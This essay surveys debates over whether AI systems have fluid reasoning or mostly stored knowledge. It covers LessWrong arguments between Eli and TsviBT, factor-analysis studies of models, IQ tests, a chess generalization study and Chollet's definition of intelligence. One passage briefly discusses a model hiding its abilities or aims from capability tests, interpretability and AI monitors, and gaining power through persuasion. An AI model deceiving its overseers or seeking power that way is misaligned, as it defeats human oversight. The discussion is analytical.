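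Smooth progress so far is compatible with a runaway later, because *r* could rise past 1 in small, equal steps. Estimates of how much each improvement contributes to the next, and of how long each round takes, would be a better guide to whether this will happen. Ruthenis's point about existing data is partly about the length of a round, since rounds would become much shorter if a system no longer had to wait for experiments. The series is still very simplified. It keeps *r* fixed within each run, but in practice *r* might fall as the easier ideas run out.

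### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety, by Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna and others, adopts part of the gradual view by assuming that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities". Much of today's safety research relies on a similar assumption, because researchers experiment on existing language models and expect their findings to apply, at least partly, to later ones. A large jump would mean they had studied the wrong kind of system.

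The assumption is compatible with very fast progress. In *rohinmshah s shortform*, Shah explained that the paper's background assumptions allow for AI systems that substantially speed up work on capabilities, in which case AI-driven safety work could speed up to match. He objected to people calling this DeepMind's plan, because the paper mentions it only as background. He also disagreed that nothing else in the paper could scale to powerful AI. His clearest counterexamples were interpretability and amplified oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI.

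Even if the assumption is correct, it may not be enough for safety, because it concerns what systems can do, and a system's abilities can grow smoothly while the way it works changes. Ruthenis expects this of a weak general intelligence, so DeepMind's researchers could see no jump in abilities and still be studying the wrong part of the system.

A LessWrong commenter objected more directly. If language models are poor at fluid reasoning and need far too much data to learn, the commenter argued, progress would slow for a while, and companies would have a strong financial incentive to look for other architectures, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun is already doing. If a company found a design that learned faster from less data and energy, capabilities could jump, and safety researchers who had spent years on language models would be unprepared. The commenter thought that weak fluid reasoning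 would delay AGI by a few years but reduce humanity's chances of surviving it.

This is a serious problem for anyone reassured by slow progress, and the cultural argument doesn't solve it. If accumulated knowledge accounts for most of the human lead, that knowledge is already written down for a more efficient learner to use, and companies have already built data centres for language models that it could run on. Developers would still have some warning if they trained progressively larger versions and tested each one, because the early versions would probably be weak. But a company that believed it was ahead and already had the computing power would have a reason to skip most of those versions.

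## The view that stored knowledge can replace fluid reasoning

The substitution view holds that AI may not need much fluid intelligence, whereas the threshold and gradual views are about how AI will come to have it. Eli, a LessWrong commenter, defended the substitution view in 2026, in a long argument with another commenter, TsviBT, under a short post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Eli thought that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 had "quite weak fluid intelligence", yet he expected AI that could outcompete humanity for power fairly soon. TsviBT had not heard a good argument for such confidence and kept asking Eli for one.

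Greenblatt explained why knowledge might make up for weak reasoning in a model when it seldom does in a person. People have limited time and memory, whereas a model can train for much longer and seems to remember far more, so it can learn inefficiently and still end up with more knowledge than anyone. He thought models were better at adapting within a short task than at learning efficiently over a long one. One participant attributed this to training, in which models had never practised anything that took days. Greenblatt partly agreed, but thought people who had only done varied eight-hour school projects could probably work out how to do a year-long one.

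### Eli's three alternatives

Eli's forecast doesn't depend on a single story about fluid intelligence. He offered three, and when TsviBT pressed him he attached rough probabilities, which he described as guesses:

- AI doesn't need fluid intelligence to become strategically superhuman. It could rely on many specialised skills, such as engineering, persuasion and corporate strategy, each at a superhuman level (80%).
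- Agents built on language models will develop fluid intelligence in the ordinary course of development, through ideas that aren't very clever (40%).
- One or two breakthroughs are missing, and armies of AI engineers will speed up the search for them (30%).

The percentages add up to more than 100 because fluid intelligence could be both unnecessary and on its way. Ordinary development and a missing breakthrough are mutually exclusive, so Eli's probabilities for them add up to a 70% chance that one or the other is right. If that is independent of whether AI needs fluid intelligence, the chance that he is wrong on every count is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. It could be as high as 20% if the alternatives tend to fail together. They might, because all of them would be less likely if models turned out to be less capable than they look.

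TsviBT said that similar probabilities would seem strange unless they came from a shared belief, such as that current systems more or less have general intelligence already. Eli conceded that this was partly fair. He said he couldn't easily tell whether one key idea is missing or only engineering work, so he gave the two possibilities similar weight. His 40% and 30% are therefore closer to one guess split in two than to separately argued estimates.

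The substitution view is the claim that AI can do without fluid intelligence. A separate and more widespread hope is that AI engineers will find whatever is missing. In the story that *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes as almost the default for AI progress, general superintelligence arrives shortly after companies automate AI research.

### Routine work and obvious ideas

Eli's main premise is that most people do almost nothing that requires fluid intelligence. They spend most of their time on routine mental tasks, and many who do reason from scratch at work would do as well or better with an enormous memory of past cases. A doctor who could compare each patient with ten million others, for example, would seldom need to work out a diagnosis from physiology.

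He thinks the same is true of research. Even geniuses spend most of their time on tasks like implementing experiments and fixing engineering problems, and if AI took over that work, they would be free for harder questions. He imagines a period in which AI does more and better engineering than human civilization ever did but still doesn't do the science. Everyone could then see that something was missing, and whoever found it could make a fortune. Eli guessed that about a quarter of the world's mathematics and computer science PhDs would be working on the problem.

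TsviBT had not considered that scenario and said that believing it would substantially shorten his timeline. His first reaction was that Eli somewhat overestimated how useful models were and somewhat underestimated how much general intelligence people used. He also doubted that researchers could simply move to the hard part once AI had done the easy part, and thought there might be strong political pressure to stop.

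Eli cites the recent history of AI as evidence that the missing pieces would be easy to find. GPT-2 worked fairly well, so OpenAI trained a bigger model on more data, and that worked. Developers then trained models on automatically generated problems in mathematics and programming, which also worked. Simple programs that let a model act as an agent failed at first, but they worked once developers improved both the models and the programs and trained them together. Eli is not an AI researcher, yet he says he had all these ideas years before the companies got them working. He doubts he could have invented the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer, without much more technical expertise. But he thinks researchers mostly list twenty obvious things to try and then try them, and that AI agents should be able to do the same.

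TsviBT interpreted the same history differently. He thought the obvious ideas had worked because the abilities were already in a huge stock of human writing, and training was a surprisingly easy way to extract them. We can learn little from that kind of success about how to build whatever produced the writing. This reply works well for pretraining but less well for models that learn from generated problems, and Eli asked him how he explained those.

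### TsviBT's objections

Eli said that models were already clearly better than he was at almost all technical thinking. TsviBT replied that this left out the most important parts, such as approaching a new field or question in a way that leads to real understanding in the long run. Eli measured how close AI was by the share of mental work it could do, weighted by the time people spend on it. That measure counts an hour spent choosing the right question the same as an hour spent fixing a bug.

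TsviBT invoked Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that applies to any process of which only part gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose that routine tasks take up 80% of a research project and AI does them instantly. The project then goes only five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20% at their old speed. If routine tasks take up half of it, the project goes twice as fast. TsviBT thought a speedup of about 1.5 or 2 times was reasonable to expect from automating AI research in the near future.

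TsviBT also thought that inventing fluid intelligence might itself require fluid intelligence. In Eli's restatement, which TsviBT accepted as roughly right, AI that is good only at problems resembling old ones is nearly irrelevant to when the invention will happen if it depends on deep new concepts. TsviBT added that the Industrial Revolution, computers and Google also freed clever people from routine work, so by Eli's reasoning each should have led to AGI very soon afterward. Eli answered that many discoveries were still missing then, whereas now there may be only engineering left, or one or two discoveries. The two disagree about how many discoveries are left.

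Greenblatt gave a better answer to the charge of circularity. He expected the systems that automate AI research to have some fluid intelligence, enough to match somewhat weaker human engineers and scientists on the relevant tasks over a few months. These systems would then continue much the same kind of research as today's, and he thought much more of it would probably be enough. His argument still assumes that fluid intelligence will improve a good deal before AI takes over the research, so it relies less than Eli's on stored knowledge replacing fluid reasoning.

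TsviBT's remaining objection is that broad performance is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but weaker evidence in a language model. He separates general intelligence from what he calls performance intelligence, the ability to do particular things well. General intelligence produces performance, but so can other things, such as brute search in a program that plays board games. Children use a lot of general intelligence to build their skills, though they also copy many from other people, and expert adults mostly use skills they acquired earlier. A person can't perform well across many areas without general intelligence, but a language model can copy the performances directly from text.

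Another participant thought models already had all the pieces of intelligence, because they can carry out each mental step of a smart person when asked, but that they didn't reliably take the right step at the right time. Someone replied that the visible steps are like a finished toaster, which is simple compared with all the concepts people needed to make one.

Eli more or less agreed with TsviBT's distinction, but attributed more of a model's ability to reinforcement learning and less to copying. Against his view is the known result that a base model, which has had only pretraining, can outperform a version that has also had reinforcement learning if it gets enough attempts at a problem. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts therefore has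 a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand. The result suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common. One participant doubted that it held for the hardest mathematics problems, where he thought the base model would need far more than a thousand attempts.

Eli and TsviBT also drew different lessons from models learning to program. Eli concluded that programming needs less general intelligence than he had thought, and that tasks in general probably do too. TsviBT concluded that tasks differ in how much they need, and that programming had turned out to need relatively little. Eli found it hard to believe that writing software and inventing algorithms could have so little in common. TsviBT's conclusion is more cautious, but he could use it to explain away any AI success unless he says beforehand which tasks need general intelligence. He did name one, which is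 to produce new concepts that other people use in science or industry, at a rate comparable to humans.

### How search produces knowledge

Eli thought it unfair to judge a model's originality only after its training has ended, because a brilliant person who couldn't form new memories would also be bad at inventing concepts. He suggested that the part of the system with something like fluid intelligence might be the training process, which users never interact with.

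Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, describes how such a process can work. He defines a system's crystallized intelligence as its performance when it does very little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network. Its fluid intelligence is the improvement it gets from using all the computation and thinking methods available to it:

fluid intelligence = performance with full thinking − performance with minimal thinking.

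This is broader than the psychologists' meaning, because it counts any useful thinking, even about a familiar problem.

His main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One neural network learned to suggest moves by training on expert human games, and a second learned to judge positions by training on games the program played against itself. The program then looked ahead through many possible continuations, using the networks to decide which to explore, and found better moves than the networks alone would have suggested. It played more games against itself this way, and training on those games improved the networks, which in turn improved the search. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same starting from only the rules. Eli pointed out that AlphaZero learns much less from each game than a person does, but became superhuman at Go within hours because it could play so many.

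The loop turns the results of thinking into knowledge that makes some later thinking unnecessary. Suppose a program wins 40% of its games against a fixed opponent without search and 90% with it. After more training, it might win 80% without search and 95% with it. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, its fluid intelligence has fallen from 50 points to 15, even though it plays better both with and without search. The definition helps show where performance comes from, but a low value can mean that the program already has the answers stored.

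Cotton-Barratt thought that the language models of early 2025 were on the borderline of completing this loop. Developers could already have a model write chains of reasoning and then train it on the good ones. But most questions about the world lack the clear feedback that Go's rules provide by determining who won, and they have far more possible answers. He still found it quite plausible that the loop could lead to transformative AI without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence. He also described a further loop, in which new knowledge leads to better methods of thinking, but he expected a system to go through the ordinary loop many times before it found a better method.

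A commenter on his post thought that directed exploration was central to the process. Trying things at random yields some new observations, but looking for informative experiments teaches far more with the same time and materials. This gives some support to TsviBT, since choosing a good experiment in an unfamiliar field is close to what he says models can't do. The commenter added that no single mind needs all the necessary abilities, so human researchers could supply the judgement while AI did the rest.

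### Where the knowledge would come from

Models need enough training data for stored knowledge to replace reasoning. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* proposes a "hungry for domain data" hypothesis about what happens when that data becomes hard to get. Companies are running out of human-written text, and the research organisation Epoch expects them to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032. Further training will then need synthetic data or much more data from particular domains, which companies can't easily get in every domain. Under the hypothesis, models also won't generalise very well, so a shortage of data in a domain will limit their performance there.

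Progress would then depend on how cheaply companies can get good data in each field:

| Domain | Likely source of new data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics, digital games | Simulation and automatic checking | Skills may not carry over to other domains |
| Robotics | Simulated physics, then robots in use | Homes, lighting and materials vary widely |
| Business operations | AI agents working in companies | Companies must first set up ways to collect the data |
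| Medicine and biology in living things | Large numbers of experiments | Experiments are expensive and interactions complex |
| Protein structure, genomics, finance | Large existing collections | Training may use up the existing stock |

The clearest prediction of this view is that models will improve at programming and mathematics much faster than at almost everything else. A forecaster who extended the trend in programming to all other work would therefore overestimate how fast models will improve at it. Advanced AI might, however, get around a shortage of data by writing better simulations, or by working out the principles of a field such as chemistry from existing data.

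The post's author sees only about a 20% chance that this dynamic seriously slows progress relative to the median forecast of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Some of the evidence in the post suggests that models do not rely on stored knowledge alone. The number of chess games in the training data has probably not changed much since 2023, yet models have become much better at chess, especially since reasoning models appeared. Models also play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without special training. They do well on ARC-AGI, although a commenter pointed to signs that one model had memorised the format of the puzzles. A purely crystallized system should stop improving after a few tokens of thought, but reasoning models often benefit from many more.

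The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a general habit of checking one's moves could come from practice on other problems. The author treats crystallized and fluid intelligence as two ends of a scale, where a pattern is more fluid if it applies to more tasks. On this view, training on enough different problems could gradually turn crystallized intelligence into fluid intelligence.

AI research has plenty of data, because so much of it is programming and companies are deliberately training models to do it. The author considers two cases. In the first, AI makes programmers much more productive, but progress still has to wait for expensive experiments and for people with the judgement to choose them. Research might then go ten times as fast after years of gruelling effort. In the second, AI learns the principles of the field well enough to overtake the best researchers, who have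 limited working memory and poor intuitions about very high-dimensional spaces. The author expects both cases to lead, probably quite soon, to a new kind of system that can reach superhuman fluid intelligence.

Until then, weak fluid intelligence would make AI easier to control. To hide its abilities or aims, a model would have to keep up a subtle deception through capability tests, inspection of its inner workings and monitoring by other AI systems, which the author thinks might require very good general reasoning. Eli's scenario is less reassuring, because a system with superhuman skill at persuasion and corporate strategy might gain a great deal of power without such reasoning.

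## Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge in a language model

Eli and TsviBT could not settle their argument, partly because neither could say how much of a model's performance came from stored knowledge and how much from reasoning. Several researchers have tried to separate the two with factor analysis, as psychologists did for people. Others test models on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task, which has so far been more informative.

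### What factor analysis can find

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each person (or model) and a column for each test. In its simplest form it assumes that

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The factor is the latent ability, and each person has one value of it. A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. If scores and factor are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%. With more than one factor, a researcher would hope to see the reasoning tests load mainly on one and the knowledge tests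 mainly on another.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that an ability can be treated as separate only if tests of it correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with tests of anything else. If a mathematics test correlates just as well with geography trivia as with another mathematics test, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

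Positive correlations throughout a table don't show that a single mechanism is responsible. Suppose rich companies buy more mathematics problems, history books and code for training than poor companies do. Their models would be better at all three subjects, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflected the companies' budgets, even if the models had learned three unrelated skills.

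Factor analysis also depends on differences between test-takers. If every model in a sample had the same amount of fluid intelligence, whether or not that amount was zero, no fluid factor could appear. A missing factor is therefore poor evidence for Ruthenis's claim that the models of 2023 had no fluid intelligence.

### A study of 591 models

The best-known attempt to separate reasoning from knowledge in language models is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The final version uses scores that Ilić and Gignac downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose 12 tests and assigned each to one of four abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge.

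All the correlations between the tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. They were all verbal, and most were very reliable because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. But the mean correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

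Ilić and Gignac did not find a fluid reasoning factor separate from the other abilities. Their statistical model with four abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they looked for a model that fitted better. The one they chose had the general factor and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

Ilić and Gignac used three tests to represent fluid reasoning, but by Kearns's standard these tests don't measure a single ability. In HellaSwag, a model must identify the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as what a dog will do next if it is trying to avoid a bath. The other two tests consist of school mathematics problems. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test called Winogrande, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of the three is a relatively pure measure of fluid reasoning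 and that they had no matrix puzzles. A better set of tests might still produce a fluid factor.

The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, which is roughly its number of weights. Scores on that factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. For the knowledge and reading factor the correlation was only 0.11, and above 45 billion parameters there was essentially no relation. Bigger models may still know more than smaller ones, because this factor covers only what the general factor leaves over. Size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. The amount and quality of training data probably matter too, but too few developers had published those details for a statistical test.

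### Other factor studies, and models as relatives

Other researchers have found anything from one factor to many. Kearns describes a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that did find a reasoning factor, alongside factors for comprehension and language modelling. But the study had only 29 models for 34 tasks, the fit was well below the usual standard, and the reasoning factor still correlated at 0.51 with comprehension. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad factors like these into several narrower skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten well-known benchmarks across 156 models. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

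Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of 19 tasks, such as keeping track of shuffled objects, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns used a statistical model that included size and allowed for percentage scores flattening near the top and bottom of the scale, two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%) replaced the dominant factor.

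Kearns attributes this to treating model size properly, but accounting for the flattening alone gave almost the same split. The dominant factor may therefore result more from the scale of the scores than from the size of the models. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of what the tasks have in common must come from something other than parameter count.

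Some of the general factor may come from the models' shared ancestry. The usual statistics assume that the cases in a sample are independent, but many of the models on Hugging Face are adjusted copies or mixtures of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac cut their initial list of 3,862 models to 591, partly by discarding models of the same size with similar names. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave much the same results, so near-copies were probably not inflating the general factor. But models with very different names can descend from the same original, and different developers train on much of the same web text. A psychologist would have a similar problem with 591 people from 30 families, who in some respects would be a sample of only 30.

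The population of models also changes far faster than human abilities do. Companies tend to release the models that did well in their own tests, and they replace them quickly, so a structure found among the models of 2024 may not hold among those of 2026.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing models with people on the same test requires a further condition called measurement invariance. People and models of equal ability must have equal chances on each item. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

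*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the ability, *y* for a particular level of it and *g* for the group. *F* gives the probabilities of the possible scores. In other words, once we know a test-taker's ability, finding out that it is a model should tell us nothing more about how it will answer.

Suppose a person and a model have the same fluid ability, and the person has a 50% chance of solving a certain matrix puzzle. If the puzzle was in the model's training data, the model's chance might be 95%. If the model can't make sense of the layout, its chance might be 10%. The score would overstate the model's ability in the first case and understate it in the second.

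Researchers can check for this by fitting a slightly fuller version of the factor equation to each group:

item score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder.

Full invariance requires the starting levels, the loadings and the spread of the remainders to match in both groups. A weaker version requires only equal loadings, which means that a given difference in ability changes the score by the same amount in both groups. Sühr and colleagues argue that without such a check, nobody can treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait.

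Even among people, what a test measures can change when they retake it. The blogger Cremieux describes a study of medical college admission exams in which students' first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades over three years. When students retook the exam, their scores depended less on intelligence and much more on memory, and no longer predicted grades. A model that has read the questions and answers is like a student retaking the exam.

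The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either the models don't have personality in the human sense or the tests don't measure it in them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes three models that tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look internally consistent even though they lacked the five-trait pattern found in people. The tests that Ilić and Gignac used were also internally consistent, but for the same reason this doesn't show that they measure the same thing in models as in people.

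There is less evidence about intelligence tests. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) develops a simple check, which is to estimate how difficult each item is for people and for models and correlate the two sets of difficulties. Cremieux did something similar with 26 matrix puzzles described in words, which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus attempted fifty times. Different groups of people mostly struggled with the same puzzles, but their results had almost no relation to Claude's. To test whether the wording was responsible, Cremieux gave the same written questions to 36 people. Their results resembled those of the other people and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

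This was an informal test of one model that is now old. Fifty runs of one model are more like repeated tests of one person than tests of fifty people, and Claude gave nearly the same answers every time. The answers therefore varied too little to check invariance directly with factor analysis.

### IQ scores for models

Researchers still give models IQ tests. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which a team led by Sherif Abdelkarim at the University of California, Irvine, gave 18 models a self-scoring test from 1996 with 14 kinds of verbal, numerical and visual questions. The smallest models, with about 7 billion parameters, had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest had estimated IQs of 111 to 131.

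These totals combine very uneven results. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. No model solved more than 20% of the puzzles that require inferring an unstated rule to find a missing number, and none could count the shapes hidden in an overlapping figure.

High verbal scores alongside low scores on the missing-number puzzles and hidden shapes could reflect good knowledge and poor fluid reasoning. The missing-number puzzles support this reading because they resemble the tests psychologists use to measure fluid ability, while some of the verbal questions test synonyms and so depend on vocabulary. The hidden shapes are weaker evidence, since a model may fail because it can't make out the picture. The verbal scores may also be too high if the training data included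 the test, which had been in print for decades.

Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, precise and balanced modes, which all ran on the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode had an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. Since the estimate changed with the instructions, it describes the model and its prompt together. These systems are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

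Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that the whole Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is the wrong framework for AI. Reddy marked the answers of models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both by exact match with an expected answer and by asking another language model whether they were right. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175. On crystallized knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact match but between 25% and 62% when marked by the other language model.

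Reddy takes this as proof of a category error, but a scoring error is much more likely. In the paper's example, a model answers "The capital of France is Paris" and adds a little history, which fails an exact match. Long answers like that can't produce perfect scores, and according to the abstract, exact-match accuracy on crystallized knowledge was close to zero. The objection from measurement invariance is sound, but this experiment adds no evidence for it.

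*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to AI. It divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, and gives each a tenth of the total score. This works as a checklist of what an educated adult can do without measurement invariance, but invariance would be needed to treat the reasoning score as an amount of the same fluid intelligence that psychologists measure in people. The total score is also unsuited to separating reasoning from knowledge, because points for either count equally.

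### Chess positions near to and far from known games

Another approach is to give one model the same kind of task at different distances from its training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) does this with 1,500 chess positions, all of which follow the same rules. Companies don't publish their training data, but chess players have recorded millions of games, so researchers can estimate which positions a model has probably seen.

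A third of the positions were familiar opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. To make 500 less familiar positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and discarded any result that was in the database. These positions still look somewhat like the early part of a normal game. For the last 500, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Few of these positions could come up in a real game.

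Each model had to name the best move. A strong chess program, Stockfish, evaluated the position before and after it, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). The loss was

loss = evaluation before − evaluation after,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000. If a player is half a pawn ahead and makes a move that leaves them 0.3 of a pawn behind, the loss is 80. A loss below 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one well above 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves counted as 1,000.

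The researchers asked for each move in two notations and got the same pattern with both. The results here are for the notation that gives a piece's starting and ending squares. GPT-5 appears twice because users can set how much it reasons before it answers.

| Model | Measure | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Legal moves | 37% | 18% | 4% |
| | Average loss | 648 | 893 | 989 |
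| GPT-4o | Legal moves | 86% | 72% | 32% |
| | Average loss | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Legal moves | 97% | 79% | 35% |
| | Average loss | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Legal moves | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| | Average loss | 9 | 70 | 287 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested with as little reasoning as possible. When the pieces were placed randomly, 52% of Gemini's moves and 72% of Claude's were illegal, compared with about 0% and 2% in familiar positions. Claude's 72% is somewhat inflated because many of its answers ran into a length limit. Without those answers, it was 54%. Even when the researchers ignored illegal moves, none of the GPT models without substantial reasoning played better in these random positions than a program that picked legal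 moves at random.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that models generalise poorly. A good move may be harder to find in a strange position, but a player who knows the rules should still know which moves are legal. They had no human results for these positions, but they cite a study in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time on a simple chess task, even when letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces.

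An appendix to the paper weakens this argument. The player to move is in check, meaning the king is under attack and the player must respond immediately, in 54% of the random placements. Only 0.4% of the familiar positions had a check, so they hardly tested this rule. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on random placements. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 22% of the random placements with a check and only about 1% of those without. Its remaining errors are mostly overlooking a check or responding to it wrongly. When there was no check, the other models still made more illegal moves as positions moved further from familiar ones, but the increase was smaller.

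Positions with randomly placed pieces may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss varied from about 4 to 54 across the three sets. Pleiss and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because a position unlike all known games can hardly have the structure of a normal position.

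### What reasoning and newer models changed

Pleiss and colleagues found that models improved most between generations in familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71% in familiar positions, 35% after random moves and 9% with random placement. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70%, 11% and 6%. The researchers suggest that newer models mainly remember more and that their ability to cope with novelty is improving more slowly.

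But this comparison leaves out most of the reasoning, one of the main things developers had added. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at moderate reasoning, the loss on randomly placed pieces falls from 849 to 287, or by about two thirds. So progress on unfamiliar positions was slow only when measured with almost no reasoning.

The researchers are also sceptical about reasoning, which they infer mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. On average, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random placement, yet reasoning reduced loss by a smaller percentage on random placements. The improvement per 1,000 tokens was 22.5% for familiar positions and 3.8% for random placements.

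This doesn't follow. The figure per token is low largely because the model used five times as many tokens, and a person would also think longer about a strange position. Percentages are misleading too, because GPT-5's losses in familiar positions were already small. Cotton-Barratt defines fluid intelligence as the improvement a system gets from thinking, and by that definition reasoning helped most where stored positions could help least. On the figures in the table, moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss per move by about 46 centipawns in familiar positions, 371 after random moves and 551 with random placement.

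That still doesn't prove fluid intelligence in the psychologists' sense. In one of the random placements, White was in check and had only one good reply. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored the check. With moderate reasoning, it responded to the check with a legal move, but the move lost the game. A routine such as "look for checks, then list the legal moves" could explain much of the improvement, and a model could have learned that routine from chess books.

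### Familiar tasks with different rules

Researchers can also change a problem's rules while keeping its familiar appearance, as with arithmetic in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, the solver first adds seven and five to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so they write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. The steps are the same as in base 10, but someone who relies on remembered base-10 sums will write 62.

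In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on tasks of this kind. The models had some success under the changed rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. A model that only recited would have failed completely under the changed rules, while if it had fully grasped the procedure, its performance should have dropped much less.

People would do worse in base 9 too, at least at first, so a drop in accuracy isn't specific to machines. Changed rules also require a model to suppress its best-practised answers, which are wrong in base 9, as well as work out new ones. The strange positions in the chess study didn't require this, because everything a model had learned about how the pieces move was still true. A model could be good at reasoning and still fail in base 9 because its habit of answering in base 10 is too strong. A high score may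 also only reflect practice, since textbooks explain base 9 and a developer can generate any number of exercises in it.

Researchers can therefore partly separate reasoning from knowledge within a single model by changing how familiar a task is or how long the model may think, but they have not reliably separated the two by comparing scores across hundreds of models. These results are compatible because companies may improve training data and reasoning at the same time. If they do, models that know more will usually also reason better, and scores for both will rise together even if the two abilities work quite differently.

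## Grid puzzles with unseen rules

A model that has practised base 9 arithmetic can do well on a test that switches to base 9, so a stricter test would give every problem its own rule. The ARC-AGI puzzles try to do this. François Chollet designed the first version to go with the definition of intelligence in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training on unlimited data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to learn new skills.

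### Intelligence as efficiency

In simplified form, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

- Value is how much we care about a task. Chollet accepts that this is a subjective choice.
- Skill is the average score that the system's finished solution would get on new examples of the task.
- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the new examples demand something that the training examples did not.
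- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it began to learn the task.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning.

Chollet defines the last three with algorithmic complexity, written *H*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If *S* is the shortest good solution to a task and *I* is the system before training, then

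priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *I*)] / *H*(*S*),

where *H*(*S* | *I*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* with the help of *I*. Suppose the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, but a system that already understands grids needs only 600 more bits to produce it. Its priors for that task are 0.4. Experience adds up a similar saving at each step of training, and a slow learner accumulates more of it because the same information stays new to it for longer.

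Suppose two systems each have priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If value and skill are both 1, the one that needed 0.4 of experience scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the one that needed 0.9 scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A system that starts with the answer scores close to zero, because its priors are high and, in Chollet's full definition, the task has almost no generalization difficulty for it.

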